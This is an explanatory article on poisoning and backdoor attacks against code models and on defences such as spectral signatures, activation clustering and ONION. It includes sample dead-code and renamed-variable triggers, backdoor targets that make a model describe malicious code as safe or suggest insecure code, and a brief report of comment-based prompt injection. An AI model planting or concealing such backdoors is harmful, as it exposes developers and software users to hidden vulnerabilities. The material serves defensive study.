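# Defending code models against poisoned training code

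## How poisoned code enters a model and where it can be caught

Code models are neural networks trained on source code to help people work with it. A code-understanding model reads code and returns a label such as "vulnerable", a ranking, or a short description such as a method name. A code-generation model writes or completes code from a prompt or from the code around the programmer's cursor. Both learn largely from code published by strangers, which makes them vulnerable to poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants.

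### How code models learn

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large body of code, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as guessing a hidden token (a word or part of a word) or predicting the next one. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller dataset for one job (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Security of Language Models for Code*). Pre-training sets are too big for anyone to read. The Stack, a common source, holds 3 terabytes of code from 30 million repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*).

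Fine-tuning sets can be small enough to check by hand. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, includes Devign, a set of 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, each manually labeled as vulnerable or not. *CodeT5+* (2023), which introduced a family of code models, follows a typical fine-tuning recipe of ten passes over 80% of those functions, with the rest kept for validation and testing. People often use very large models without fine-tuning them.

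Five tasks recur in the research on poisoning:

- Defect detection: decide whether a piece of code contains a flaw that could help someone attack the software.
- Clone detection: decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing.
- Code search: rank code snippets by how well they answer a query in ordinary language.
- Summarisation: describe a piece of code in a few words. Predicting a method's name from its body is a close relative.
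- Completion: predict the tokens or the line that should come next.

In their 2024 review, Chen and colleagues classify code summarisation as a generation task because its output is text. For security, it fits better with the understanding tasks, because a wrong description misleads a reader, whereas a bad completion can put a weakness directly into a product.

The tasks also differ in who supplies the correct answer, which determines how much an attacker can do just by publishing code. In the code-search data that Lu and colleagues use, each function is paired with a query taken from the first paragraph of its documentation, so the function's author writes both. In completion, the answer is the next piece of the file. In Devign, human annotators set the labels, so an attacker would have to mislead them or tamper with the dataset afterward. Tampering is conceivable because datasets and pre-trained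 models circulate through public sites, but it requires more than a GitHub account. Formal threat models usually ignore this difference and assume that the attacker can choose both the code and the label.

### Poisoning and backdoors

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, whereas some other poisoning only aims to make a model worse. The output the attacker wants is called the target. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) defines a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation *t* turns an input *x* into a slightly different input *t(x)*, and the target operation *r* turns the correct output *y* into *r(y)*. The attacker mixes a small number of pairs *(t(x), r(y))* into the ordinary pairs *(x, y)*. A model trained on the mixture should still return *y* for *x*, but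 return *r(y)* for *t(x)*. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker added.

A static target is the same for every triggered input. For example, a malware detector might label any program that contains the trigger as safe. A dynamic target varies with the input because it modifies the correct answer. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give the example of a model that adds "This method is thread safe" to the start of an otherwise accurate description.

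Two related threats need no poisoned training data. First, hostile text can reach a model while it is being used. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) placed insecure instructions in code comments, without access to weights or training data, and got vulnerable code in 77.4–92.3% of completions from ten open-weight models, compared with 1.7–5.1% on ordinary tasks. Second, criminals can tamper with the software around a model. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes a malicious build of a coding assistant's editor extension that opened remote access to developers' machines in October 2026 and may have reached 5,000 users of the Cursor editor.

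### One function in four versions

Unlike a trigger in an essay, a trigger in code must leave the program able to compile, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Ideally, the program also does the same job as before. The four Python functions below all return the square of *x*.

```python
# 1. Clean
def f(x):
    r = x * x
    return r

# 2. Fixed dead-code trigger
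def f(x):
    if sin(x) < -2: print("s")
    r = x * x
    return r

# 3. Grammatical dead-code trigger
def f(x):
    while random() < -68: print("s3")
    r = x * x
    return r

# 4. Identifier trigger
def f(x):
    r_rb = x * x
    return r_rb
```

The sine of a number is never below −1, and `random()` returns a value between 0 and 1, so neither `print` statement ever runs. Code that never runs, or runs without changing anything, is called dead code. None of the additions harms the program, and they matter only if the model has learned to associate them with a target.

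A fixed trigger is the same in every poisoned example, so a defender who finds one copy can search for the rest. A grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules, so there is no single string to search for. In the grammar that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give, the attacker randomly picks `if` or `while`, a number from −100 to 0 and one of four messages, which makes 808 possible lines. They found grammatical triggers almost as effective as fixed ones. An identifier trigger is part of the name of a variable or function, so it adds no statement to the code.

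Attackers can also create triggers without using odd names or extra lines. Ye and colleagues replaced common constructions with rarer equivalent ones, so the trigger was the coding style. On average, automated defences detected these poisoned examples at a rate more than 25% lower than examples with inserted triggers.

### Why a compiler cannot strip out the triggers

Compilers delete dead code to make programs smaller and faster, and the same procedure can remove it from a training corpus when the condition guarding it is as simple as `1 < 0`. But a compiler removes only code it can prove has no effect, and it may lack the knowledge needed for the proof. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that clang/LLVM, an industrial compiler, cannot tell that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a Java verifier that uses much more powerful logical reasoning, failed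 on the same expression.

Better tools would narrow the gap but not close it, because computability theory shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether a given line will ever run. Any cleaning tool must therefore leave some dead code in place or delete some live code. A corpus cleaner can tolerate more wrong deletions than a compiler can, since each one spoils one training example rather than a running product. Wrong deletions still matter, because legitimate programs contain debugging branches and defensive checks that look much like a trigger.

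Ye and colleagues are more optimistic about the simple cases. They argue that static analysis, which checks code without running it, can remove unreachable branches when combined with human review, and that renaming every variable in the dataset by one uniform scheme defeats identifier triggers. Both are reasonable first steps, but renaming removes information that models rely on heavily. When Lu and colleagues replaced function and variable names with neutral placeholders, the code-search score of CodeBERT, a widely used pre-trained model, fell from 0.869 to 0.507. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the correct snippet in the results, averaged over all queries, so 1 means the correct snippet always comes first. The drop doesn't show how a model trained only on renamed code would score, but it does show why developers are reluctant to discard names.

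### A wrong label and a weak line of code

In a label flip, an attacker gives an input the wrong label. For example, an attacker might insert a trigger into a function that copies data without checking its length, then change its label in a defect-detection dataset from "vulnerable" to "safe". Someone who rereads the function or runs a second detector over it has some chance of noticing the contradiction, though not always a good one. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) reports a defect detector with 60.14% accuracy on clean data, which is modest for a yes-or-no question. A second detector of that quality would also disagree with many unpoisoned labels.

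Files in a completion corpus have no labels. The model is trained to predict the next token, so whatever token comes next in a file counts as the correct answer. An attacker can use files with, for example, an outdated encryption setting to install an insecure-suggestion backdoor, which makes the model suggest working code with a security weakness. These files contain no mismatch between input and answer for defenders to look for.

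Insecure code is also common without any attacker. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the public repositories that models are trained on as largely uncurated and full of insecure patterns. Models reproduce these patterns in their output. Munir and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Pearce and colleagues that roughly 40% of completions from GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, contained weaknesses in security-relevant scenarios. Munir and colleagues found a rate below 6% in their own benign tasks, but those were ordinary coding jobs, not scenarios chosen for their security risk. Finding a weakness in a training file is therefore little evidence that someone put it there on purpose.

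The person who supplies the trigger may also differ. With a poisoned malware detector, the attacker submits the program containing the trigger. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) showed that poisoning a code completion model can change its behaviour on other users' code. The trigger can be something already in the victim's file, so the attacker need not be present when the backdoor activates.

### Four points at which a defender can act

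A defender can step in at four points, and each offers a different view.

| Point | What the defender can see | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, before the model goes into use | All training examples, with labels where they exist | Find suspicious examples, remove them and train on the rest |
| The trained model | The weights, and often a few clean examples, but not always the training data | Search for hidden triggers and train the behaviour away |
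| The incoming input | One piece of code and the model's output for it | Remove or replace the suspicious part |
| The aftermath of an incident | A known bad output, and whatever training data and records remain | Find the files responsible |

Defenders can begin checking the corpus with static analysis, or with a parser that turns each file into an abstract syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. They can also use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) describes a perplexity-based method that needs only a few clean code snippets and no labels. Other methods look for outliers among representations, the lists of numbers that encode inputs in a model's inner layers, but the defender must first train a model on the suspect data.

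The owner of a finished model can try trigger inversion, a search for the input tokens that would activate a suspected backdoor. If the search succeeds, the owner can use unlearning, which is further training that makes the model stop showing the behaviour. Both methods suit people who have downloaded a model and never seen its training data. Cleaning the input, or purification, requires even less access, and some forms need only the model's outputs. However, it has to be done for every request because the backdoor stays in the model. Tracing after an incident comes too late for the first victim, but it can lead to the poisoned files so that they can be left out of the next model, provided that someone has kept the training corpus.

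*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who can read the training set, watch the training, inspect the model and analyse what users send. Few defenders can do all four. The company that built the model can, but a firm that takes weights from a public site starts with the trained model, and a customer of a hosted assistant sees only inputs and outputs.

The literature often uses a three-part scheme instead: pre-training, in-training and post-training defences. Here "pre-training" covers anything done before training begins, not the pre-training stage. In-training defences change the learning procedure so that the model learns a trigger more slowly, and they are uncommon. In a 2024 review of papers up to August of that year, Chen and colleagues counted sixteen on backdoor attacks against code models and four on defences, only one of which worked during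 training.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target. The exact definition varies. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use the plain probability that *F(t(x)) = r(y)*. In their 2024 review, Chen and colleagues give a stricter formula, which counts an input only if a clean model would not have given the target anyway:

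success rate = (inputs where the poisoned model gives the target with the trigger, and a clean model does not give it without the trigger) ÷ (all inputs tested)

The choice of definition matters most when there are only two labels. If a clean detector already labels 40% of vulnerable functions as safe, a trigger that does nothing will score 40% on the plain definition and zero on the strict one. Code search needs another measure, the average normalised rank, which is the triggered snippet's position divided by the length of the results list, averaged over queries. A lower number means a stronger attack.

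Researchers also measure performance on clean inputs, because developers would reject a model that had visibly deteriorated. They use accuracy for defect detection, mean reciprocal rank for search, and overlap with a human-written description for summarisation. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* reports an average attack success rate of 98.3% with negligible losses on clean data, so an ordinary quality test will not reveal a backdoor of this kind.

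For a defence that sorts training examples into poisoned and clean, recall is the share of poisoned examples it finds, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Both need to be read together with the poisoning rate, which affects how many of the flagged examples are poisoned. If 200 of 20,000 training examples are poisoned, a defence with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate finds 180 of them but also flags 990 clean ones, so about 85% of what it flags is clean. If only 20 are poisoned, the same defence finds 18 and flags 999 clean ones. Deleting a thousand clean examples may be a small loss, but reading them all would be a lot of work for a human reviewer.

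A trigger's high success rate does not by itself prove that anyone has poisoned the model. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers in models trained only on clean data and found "natural backdoors", tokens that push a model towards one answer because of accidental patterns in its training set. In defect detection, the best tokens changed the prediction for 62% to 74% of inputs on UniXcoder, a pre-trained code model, but for only 3% to 10% on CodeT5. Deliberately planted triggers had success rates close to 100% on every defect detector they tested.

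How natural these triggers are is debatable. One was `filename`, which appears in 3.66% of the Python training samples. Replacing the variable name `path` with it moved a snippet with a hard-coded secret from sixth to second place in a search. Another was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, which programmers are unlikely to type and which includes a part that never occurs in the training data. It looks more like an input built to fool the model than a habit learned from real code. Either way, a tool that searches a finished model for triggers may well find some in an unpoisoned model, so it needs a rule for distinguishing them from planted triggers.

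## Outlier detection in a method-naming model: spectral signatures and activation clustering

One way to find poisoned examples in a corpus is to train a model on it and look for outliers among the model's representations, since the trigger may have set those examples apart. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi built such a defence for models that predict a method's name from its body. They believed they were the first to study backdoors in neural models of code. Later studies commonly copied their settings, which worked poorly against several attacks.

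### An idea from image recognition

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced the spectral signatures method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding as few as 250 mislabelled images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, made a network misclassify more than 90% of marked test images.

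The mark barely stands out in the raw pixels, and Tran et al. found nothing useful when they searched there for outliers. It was much easier to detect inside the trained network. A mark that always appears with one label predicts that label well, so training amplifies it, and the marked images separate from the clean ones in the network's later layers. Removing the images that were outliers in those layers and retraining brought the error rate on marked images to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

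Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must work. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The method reliably separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. With 5% poison, the condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and with 1%, about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the tightest constants. It does show how the task gets harder as the poison gets rarer.

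### The algorithm, step by step

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's version for code has seven steps.

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including whatever poison it contains.
2. Run every training example *x* through the model and record its representation R(*x*), a list of *d* numbers.
3. Average all the representations to get R̂, and subtract R̂ from each one. What remains is the example's deviation from the typical example.
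4. Stack the deviations into a matrix with one row per example, and compute its top *k* right singular vectors. These are the *k* directions in which the examples vary most, in descending order.
5. Score each example by the size of its deviation along those *k* directions.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the assumed poisoning rate.
7. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.

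The score in step 5 is

s(*x*) = ‖(R(*x*) − R̂) Vᵀ‖₂

where V is the *k* × *d* matrix whose rows are the singular vectors. Multiplying by Vᵀ gives *k* numbers, one for each direction, and the score is the square root of the sum of their squares. With *k* = 1 the ranking is the same as in the image version.

The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin for an imperfect ranking. Even with a perfect ranking, the developer would discard one clean example for every two poisoned ones. The developer also has to supply the poisoning rate, which is unknown in practice.

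Tran and colleagues ran the procedure on each label's images separately, so their 250 poisoned images made up 5% of the group inspected but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. A method name, however, is a sequence of words with a huge number of possible values, and the defender doesn't know which name the attacker chose. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore had to put all examples into one pool, where the poison must stand out against every kind of variation in ordinary code.

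### Why one direction was not enough

In images, the trigger was a pixel or a tiny shape, and one direction captured it. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that one direction often failed to capture the trigger in code. They reasoned that an inserted statement changes a program's structure in several ways at once, so it may show up in several directions.

An invented example shows another way a single direction can fail. Suppose each representation has two numbers. The first reflects the function's length and has a standard deviation of 10 among clean examples. The second has a standard deviation of 1 among clean examples, but a trigger raises it by 50.

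- With 5% poison, the variance of the second number is about 120, against 100 for the first. The top singular vector points at the trigger, and *k* = 1 is enough.
- With 1% poison, the variance of the second number is only about 26. The top singular vector now points at length, so a detector with *k* = 1 deletes the longest and shortest functions and catches poison only by chance. With *k* = 2 the score includes the trigger direction, and the poisoned examples take almost all the top places.

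Adding directions doesn't always make the method work, because the extra directions also capture ordinary variation. If the trigger raised the second number by 20 instead of 50, then at 1% poison even *k* = 2 would catch only about one poisoned example in seven, because clean functions of unusual length would outrank the rest. Similarly, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found in their experiments that recall often rose sharply as *k* went above 1, especially at low poisoning rates, but not steadily. They chose *k* = 10 as a compromise between performance and the amount of computation.

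### Which layer to look at

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained two kinds of model on two datasets from open-source projects, one with about 490,000 Java methods and the other with about 408,000 Python functions. Seq2seq reads code as a plain sequence of tokens. Code2seq parses the code into an abstract syntax tree and reads a sample of paths between the tree's leaves. Both have an encoder, which turns the code into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the name one word at a time.

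They compared two representations of each method. The first is the encoder output, a single summary of the whole method. The second is the set of context vectors that the decoder uses to generate the name. For each word of the name, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's partial results, with more weight on the parts relevant to that word. A method with a three-word name has three context vectors, and its score is the highest of their three scores.

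The fixed trigger was the line `if random() < 0: print("fail")` at the start of the method. The grammatical triggers came from a larger grammar than the 808-line one described earlier, with several mathematical functions in its conditions. With a static target, the attacker named every poisoned method `create entry`. With a dynamic target, the attacker put `new` in front of the correct name. The table gives selected static-target results. Each cell shows the recall, followed in parentheses by the attack success rate after deletion and retraining.

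| Model and language | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq, Java | Fixed | 1% | 99.6% (0%) | 0% (99.9%) |
| Seq2seq, Java | Grammatical | 1% | 3.9% (97.6%) | 0% (98.0%) |
| Seq2seq, Java | Grammatical | 5% | 99.9% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Seq2seq, Python | Grammatical | 1% | 99.8% (0%) | 35.7% (93.5%) |
| Code2seq, Java | Fixed | 1% | 0% (92.2%) | 64.5% (88.6%) |
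| Code2seq, Java | Fixed | 5% | 17.6% (97.8%) | 96.9% (2.2%) |
| Code2seq, Java | Grammatical | 5% | 6.0% (97.9%) | 96.0% (31.6%) |

At its best, the method removed the backdoor completely. But on the Java seq2seq model at 1% poisoning, detection from the encoder output found 99.6% of the fixed triggers and only 3.9% of the grammatical ones. Randomness in the trigger can't fully explain this gap, because the same kind of trigger at the same rate was almost fully detectable in Python. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi list the case as an exception to generally good results. A defender relying on the method would want to know the cause, because nothing in the procedure shows that detection has failed on this dataset.

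For code2seq on Java, detection using the encoder output failed at every poisoning rate. The encoder output is an unweighted average over all the paths in the method, which probably dilutes the signal from the few that run through the trigger. Detection using the context vectors worked at poisoning rates of 5% and above, with recall between 93% and 98%. At 1%, recall was only 64.5% for fixed triggers and 34.2% for grammatical ones, too low to disable either backdoor. On Python, recall at 1% was much higher, at 96.6% and 83.8% respectively.

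Other representations did worse. Averaging the input embeddings, which represent individual tokens before the model processes them, gave recall between 1% and 4% on the Java seq2seq model. Averaging each method's context vectors into one worked for static targets but mostly failed for dynamic ones.

Dynamic targets were harder to plant. Even at 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded on fewer than 70% of triggered Java methods, and on only about 18% in Python with seq2seq. They could also be harder to detect. On the Java seq2seq model with 5% fixed triggers, detection using the encoder output found less than half of the poisoned examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi didn't try counting the method names in the dataset, which might have exposed the static target. At 1% poisoning, one method in every hundred has the same name, `create entry`.

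### What the percentages mean for 500,000 files

If an attacker poisons 5,000 files in a corpus of 500,000, with one method per file, the poisoning rate is 1%. The defense deletes 7,500 files if the defender guesses this rate correctly.

| | Recall of 99.6% | Recall of 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files deleted | 4,980 | 195 |
| Poisoned files that stay | 20 | 4,805 |
| Clean files lost | 2,520 | 7,305 |

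In the second case, poisoned files make up 0.98% of the remaining corpus, so the defender has done two training runs and barely reduced the poisoning rate. Deleting 7,500 files at random would have removed about 75 poisoned ones, so a recall of 3.9% is only slightly better than chance.

A backdoor can survive even when detection removes most of the poisoned functions. With 1% fixed triggers in Python, detection using the seq2seq model's context vectors found 56.6% of the poisoned functions, and the retrained model still gave the attacker's name for 98.7% of triggered inputs. At those rates, 2,170 poisoned files would remain in the 500,000-file corpus. The code2seq model trained on 5% grammatical triggers kept a partly working backdoor even at 96% recall.

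Deleting some clean files along with the poisoned ones does little harm at low poisoning rates. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that cleaning did not harm performance, and their results for Java with seq2seq are consistent with this. F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words in the predicted names match the real ones, stayed within half a point of its original 36.4. For Python, however, when they deleted 15% of the data to counter 10% poisoning, the seq2seq model's F1 fell from 26.7 on clean data to between 23.4 and 24.9.

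### Activation clustering

Spectral signatures rank examples from most to least suspicious. Activation clustering, a method from the same period, sorts them into two groups and then checks whether one of the groups is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a poisoned example and a clean one can get the same label for different reasons. A network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign by its own features, but labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of a sticker. This difference should appear in the activations, which are the values that the network's units take while it processes an input.

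Their procedure trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the activations of the last hidden layer for every example, and separates them by label. It compresses each label's activations to ten numbers per example, then applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two clusters. K-means looks for the split that makes each cluster as tight as possible. (Its *k* is the number of clusters and has nothing to do with the *k* of spectral signatures.)

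K-means produces two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender needs a way to judge whether either cluster contains poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three methods.

- Relative size: a clean label tends to split into two clusters of similar size, at worst about 70 to 30 in their tests, whereas poison usually forms a small cluster of its own. The defender has to assume a maximum share of poison.
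- Silhouette score: this measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned labels mostly scored at least 0.15 and clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned labels scored 0.10 and 0.09, inside the clean range.
- Reclassification: train a new network without the suspicious cluster and let it label that cluster. If it mostly assigns some other label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Reclassification was the most reliable but needed the most computation, because it requires another training run. Activation clustering identified almost every poisoned example in tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the film review test, the attackers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them as negative. K-means split the reviews into clusters of 479 and 4,798, and the smaller cluster contained positive reviews labelled as negative.

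These successes came at high poisoning rates, between 10% and 33% of the targeted label. The trigger also has to leave a strong trace. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned examples overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues had success with that kind of trigger.

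The invented example with two numbers suggests why rare poison is also difficult for clustering. With 5% poison, k-means gets the tightest clusters by separating the triggered functions from the clean ones. With 1%, it gets tighter clusters by splitting the clean functions into long and short, which scatters the poison across both clusters. Raising *k* can fix this for spectral signatures, but plain two-way clustering has no equivalent setting.

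Activation clustering is also weaker on code because method names and descriptions don't fall into a small set of classes that it can examine one at a time. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), which tested both defences on the pre-trained model CodeBERT, therefore clustered the whole dataset at once. It flattened CodeBERT's encoder output, more than 190,000 numbers per function, and reduced it to three by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The paper attributes this setting to the original work by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, but they used three principal components only for their plots. For detection they used ten components and a different technique, which they had found more effective. This difference in configuration may partly explain activation clustering's weak results on code.

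### Spectral signatures on a pre-trained model

The 2020 experiments used models trained from scratch. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* repeated the test on CodeBERT's representations, with 300,000 Python functions, a 5% poisoning rate and the same two kinds of dead-code trigger. The test deleted as many examples as had been poisoned, so precision equals recall.

Fixed and grammatical triggers were still easy to find in summarisation, with recall of about 94% to 95% for *k* of 1, 2 or 3. Method naming again needed more than one direction, as recall for grammatical triggers rose from 41.1% with *k* = 1 to 90.8% with *k* = 2. Triggers that renamed variables evaded detection far more often than those that inserted dead code.

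Recall was low at lower poisoning rates, as it was for Java. For grammatical triggers in method naming, it fell from 86.8% at 5% poisoning to 12.1% at 1% and to zero at 0.5%. Recall was higher for fixed triggers, at 87.2% with 1% poisoning and 46.3% with 0.5%.

### The 2025 re-examination

Many studies had reused *k* = 10 and the factor of 1.5, so poorly chosen settings might explain some of the method's reported failures. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, tested this on Python summarisation. They tried seven values of *k* from 1 to 50, representations from CodeBERT and the newer pre-trained model CodeT5, and deletion of either 10% or 15% of the dataset. They ran these 28 settings against fixed triggers, grammatical triggers and renamed variables, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The 252 combinations took 1,260 hours on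 a high-end graphics processor.

Instead of stopping at recall, they retrained the model each time and measured the attack success rate under defence. A triggered input counts as a success only if the detector fails to flag it and the retrained model gives the attacker's target. The measure therefore credits the defender with screening incoming code as well as cleaning the training data. These are the results for dead-code triggers:

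| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine attacks, and that switching to the best setting lowered attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. In one of the six the gain was zero, because both settings had already stopped the attack. More importantly, they found the best setting for each attack by trying all 28 and comparing the results. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so the right-hand column shows what the method could achieve with perfect tuning.

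No single setting worked best in every case. At 1% poisoning, *k* of 15 or more mostly brought attack success to zero, while *k* below 10 mostly left it at 100%. At 5% and 10%, small values such as 2 or 3 worked better. This fits the invented example. Common poison dominates the first few directions, and further ones only add noise, whereas ordinary variation in code obscures rare poison.

These figures also depend on the deletion budget. At 1% poisoning, Le and colleagues deleted at least ten times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. In the corpus of 500,000 files, that means deleting 50,000 to 75,000 files to remove 5,000 poisoned ones. In the settings they list, the summarisation score on clean inputs never fell more than about one point below its original 17.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human-written text. A developer with plenty of data might accept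 that trade-off. At 10% poisoning, a 10% budget would remove all the poison only if every poisoned example ranked above every clean one.

### Choosing settings without knowing the poison

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of computation, so researchers often choose settings by recall. Le and colleagues found that recall was a weak guide to attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean that the two always put the settings in the same order. They recommend the negative predictive value, the share of kept examples that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.76.

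Across different poisoning rates, that advantage makes sense. A recall of 90% leaves 0.1% of the original dataset poisoned if the attacker started with 1%, but a full 1% if the attacker started with 10%. Within one poisoning rate, the reported advantage is harder to understand. If the number of poisoned examples and the number of deletions are both fixed, then

negative predictive value = 1 − (poisoned examples × (1 − recall)) ÷ examples kept

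so higher recall always means a higher value, and both measures must rank the settings identically. Mixing 10% and 15% deletions alters the number kept by only about 6%. Yet at 5% poisoning Le and colleagues report a correlation of −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the negative predictive value. The definitions can't account for a gap of that size, and the result needs checking.

Neither measure helps a defender directly, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned. A defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of the data and tune the method to find it, but the settings would suit that trigger and that poisoning rate.

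Le and colleagues also propose a way to guess whether the poisoning rate is high or low. Developers usually set aside part of the collected data for testing, so the test set is poisoned at the same rate as the training set. A backdoored model answers the poisoned test items perfectly, which inflates its score. On summarisation with grammatical triggers, BLEU rose from 17.5 to 18.0 at 1% poisoning, to 21.5 at 5% and to 25.6 at 10%. Le and colleagues therefore advise assuming a high rate and using a small *k* if the score is far above the published one, and otherwise assuming a low rate and using a large *k*.

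The check takes almost no effort, but it needs a trustworthy published score for the same model and task, which a company training on its own collection may not have. A half-point rise could have many causes other than poisoning, so the check can't distinguish 1% poisoning from none.

The results also depended on which model produced the representations. CodeBERT protected better against dead-code triggers. Against fixed triggers at 10% poisoning, its best setting cut attack success to 42%, while CodeT5's best setting left it at 100%. CodeT5, the newer model, did better against renamed variables. Both models are small compared with those in current coding assistants, and Le and colleagues left a full study of larger models, and of tasks such as code generation, to future work.

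## Renamed variables as triggers: a stress test of the early defences

A dead-code trigger adds the same sort of strange statement to every poisoned file, which a detector can look for. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who only renames variables, using different names in each file. Averaged over two tasks, the spectral signatures defence cut the success rate of dead-code triggers from 100% to about 11%, but that of renamed variables only from about 97% to 85%. Later tests on other models gave less one-sided results.

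### A different name in every file

The attack, called AFRAIDOOR, renames a function's local variables and changes nothing else, so the program behaves as before. It might rename `count` to `buffer` in one function and `path` to `index` in another. The attacker picks names that already push a model slightly towards the target output, so no single string marks the poisoned files. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker renames the variables in a new piece of code by the same method. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

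Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained models (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5) on the same data as in their dead-code tests, again with 5% of it poisoned. For the summarisation task, they gave every poisoned function the description "This function is to load train data from the disk safely." A poisoned model would give the same reassuring description to a malicious function with the right variable names. For method naming, the target was "Load data".

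They called their triggers "adaptive" because each one depends on the function it is in. They gave three reasons why such triggers should be harder to detect than dead code. First, renaming changes only a few tokens, so each poisoned function's representation stays close to that of the original. Second, the changes differ between functions, so the poisoned representations don't cluster together. Third, the new names already push a model towards the target output, so the poisoned representations move closer to those of clean examples with similar outputs. By contrast, a fixed trigger shifts the representations of thousands of functions in the same direction, which is the pattern that spectral signatures detect.

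### Testing the defences on AFRAIDOOR

The table shows how spectral signatures performed at 5% poisoning. Recall is averaged over one, two and three directions, and attack success over the three models. As in Le and colleagues' tests, the detector screens triggered inputs as well as training data.

| Task | Trigger | Recall | Attack success before defence | Attack success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
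| Summarisation | Adaptive | 1.42% | 95.94% | 92.98% |
| Summarisation | Fixed | 94.71% | 100% | 8.23% |
| Summarisation | Grammatical | 94.97% | 100% | 9.70% |
| Method naming | Adaptive | 29.81% | 97.77% | 77.05% |
| Method naming | Fixed | 89.34% | 100% | 12.71% |
| Method naming | Grammatical | 74.51% | 100% | 14.41% |

Deleting 5% of the functions at random would have removed about 5% of the poisoned ones. In summarisation, spectral signatures did worse than that on adaptive triggers, because they ranked the functions with renamed variables as slightly less anomalous than the clean ones.

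The low success rates for dead code may overstate how well the defence works. In one method-naming test, spectral signatures found 87.24% of the fixed triggers, and the attack succeeded on 12.76% of triggered inputs with both CodeBERT and CodeT5. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the retrained models still had the whole backdoor and that the defence worked only by blocking triggered inputs. The defence's performance also depends on its settings. Le and colleagues found that, with ten directions, it barely affected fixed triggers in summarisation at this poisoning rate.

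The second defence was ONION, a form of outlier-word removal, which deletes the words that make an input most surprising to a language model. Yang and colleagues let it examine as many words as the trigger contained. In summarisation, with a language model trained on code, 41.58% of the words it picked belonged to the trigger when the trigger was fixed, 21.33% when it was grammatical and 13.22% when it was adaptive. (Some of the method-naming figures repeat these to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.)

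ONION stopped nearly all the fixed triggers by deleting one word. Against grammatical triggers in summarisation, deleting one word stopped 3.33% of attacks, and deleting five stopped more than 95%. ONION did far worse against adaptive triggers, and deleting more words barely helped. It relies on a few out-of-place words carrying the whole trigger, but renamed variables are spread throughout a function, so several remain after it deletes the most suspicious ones.

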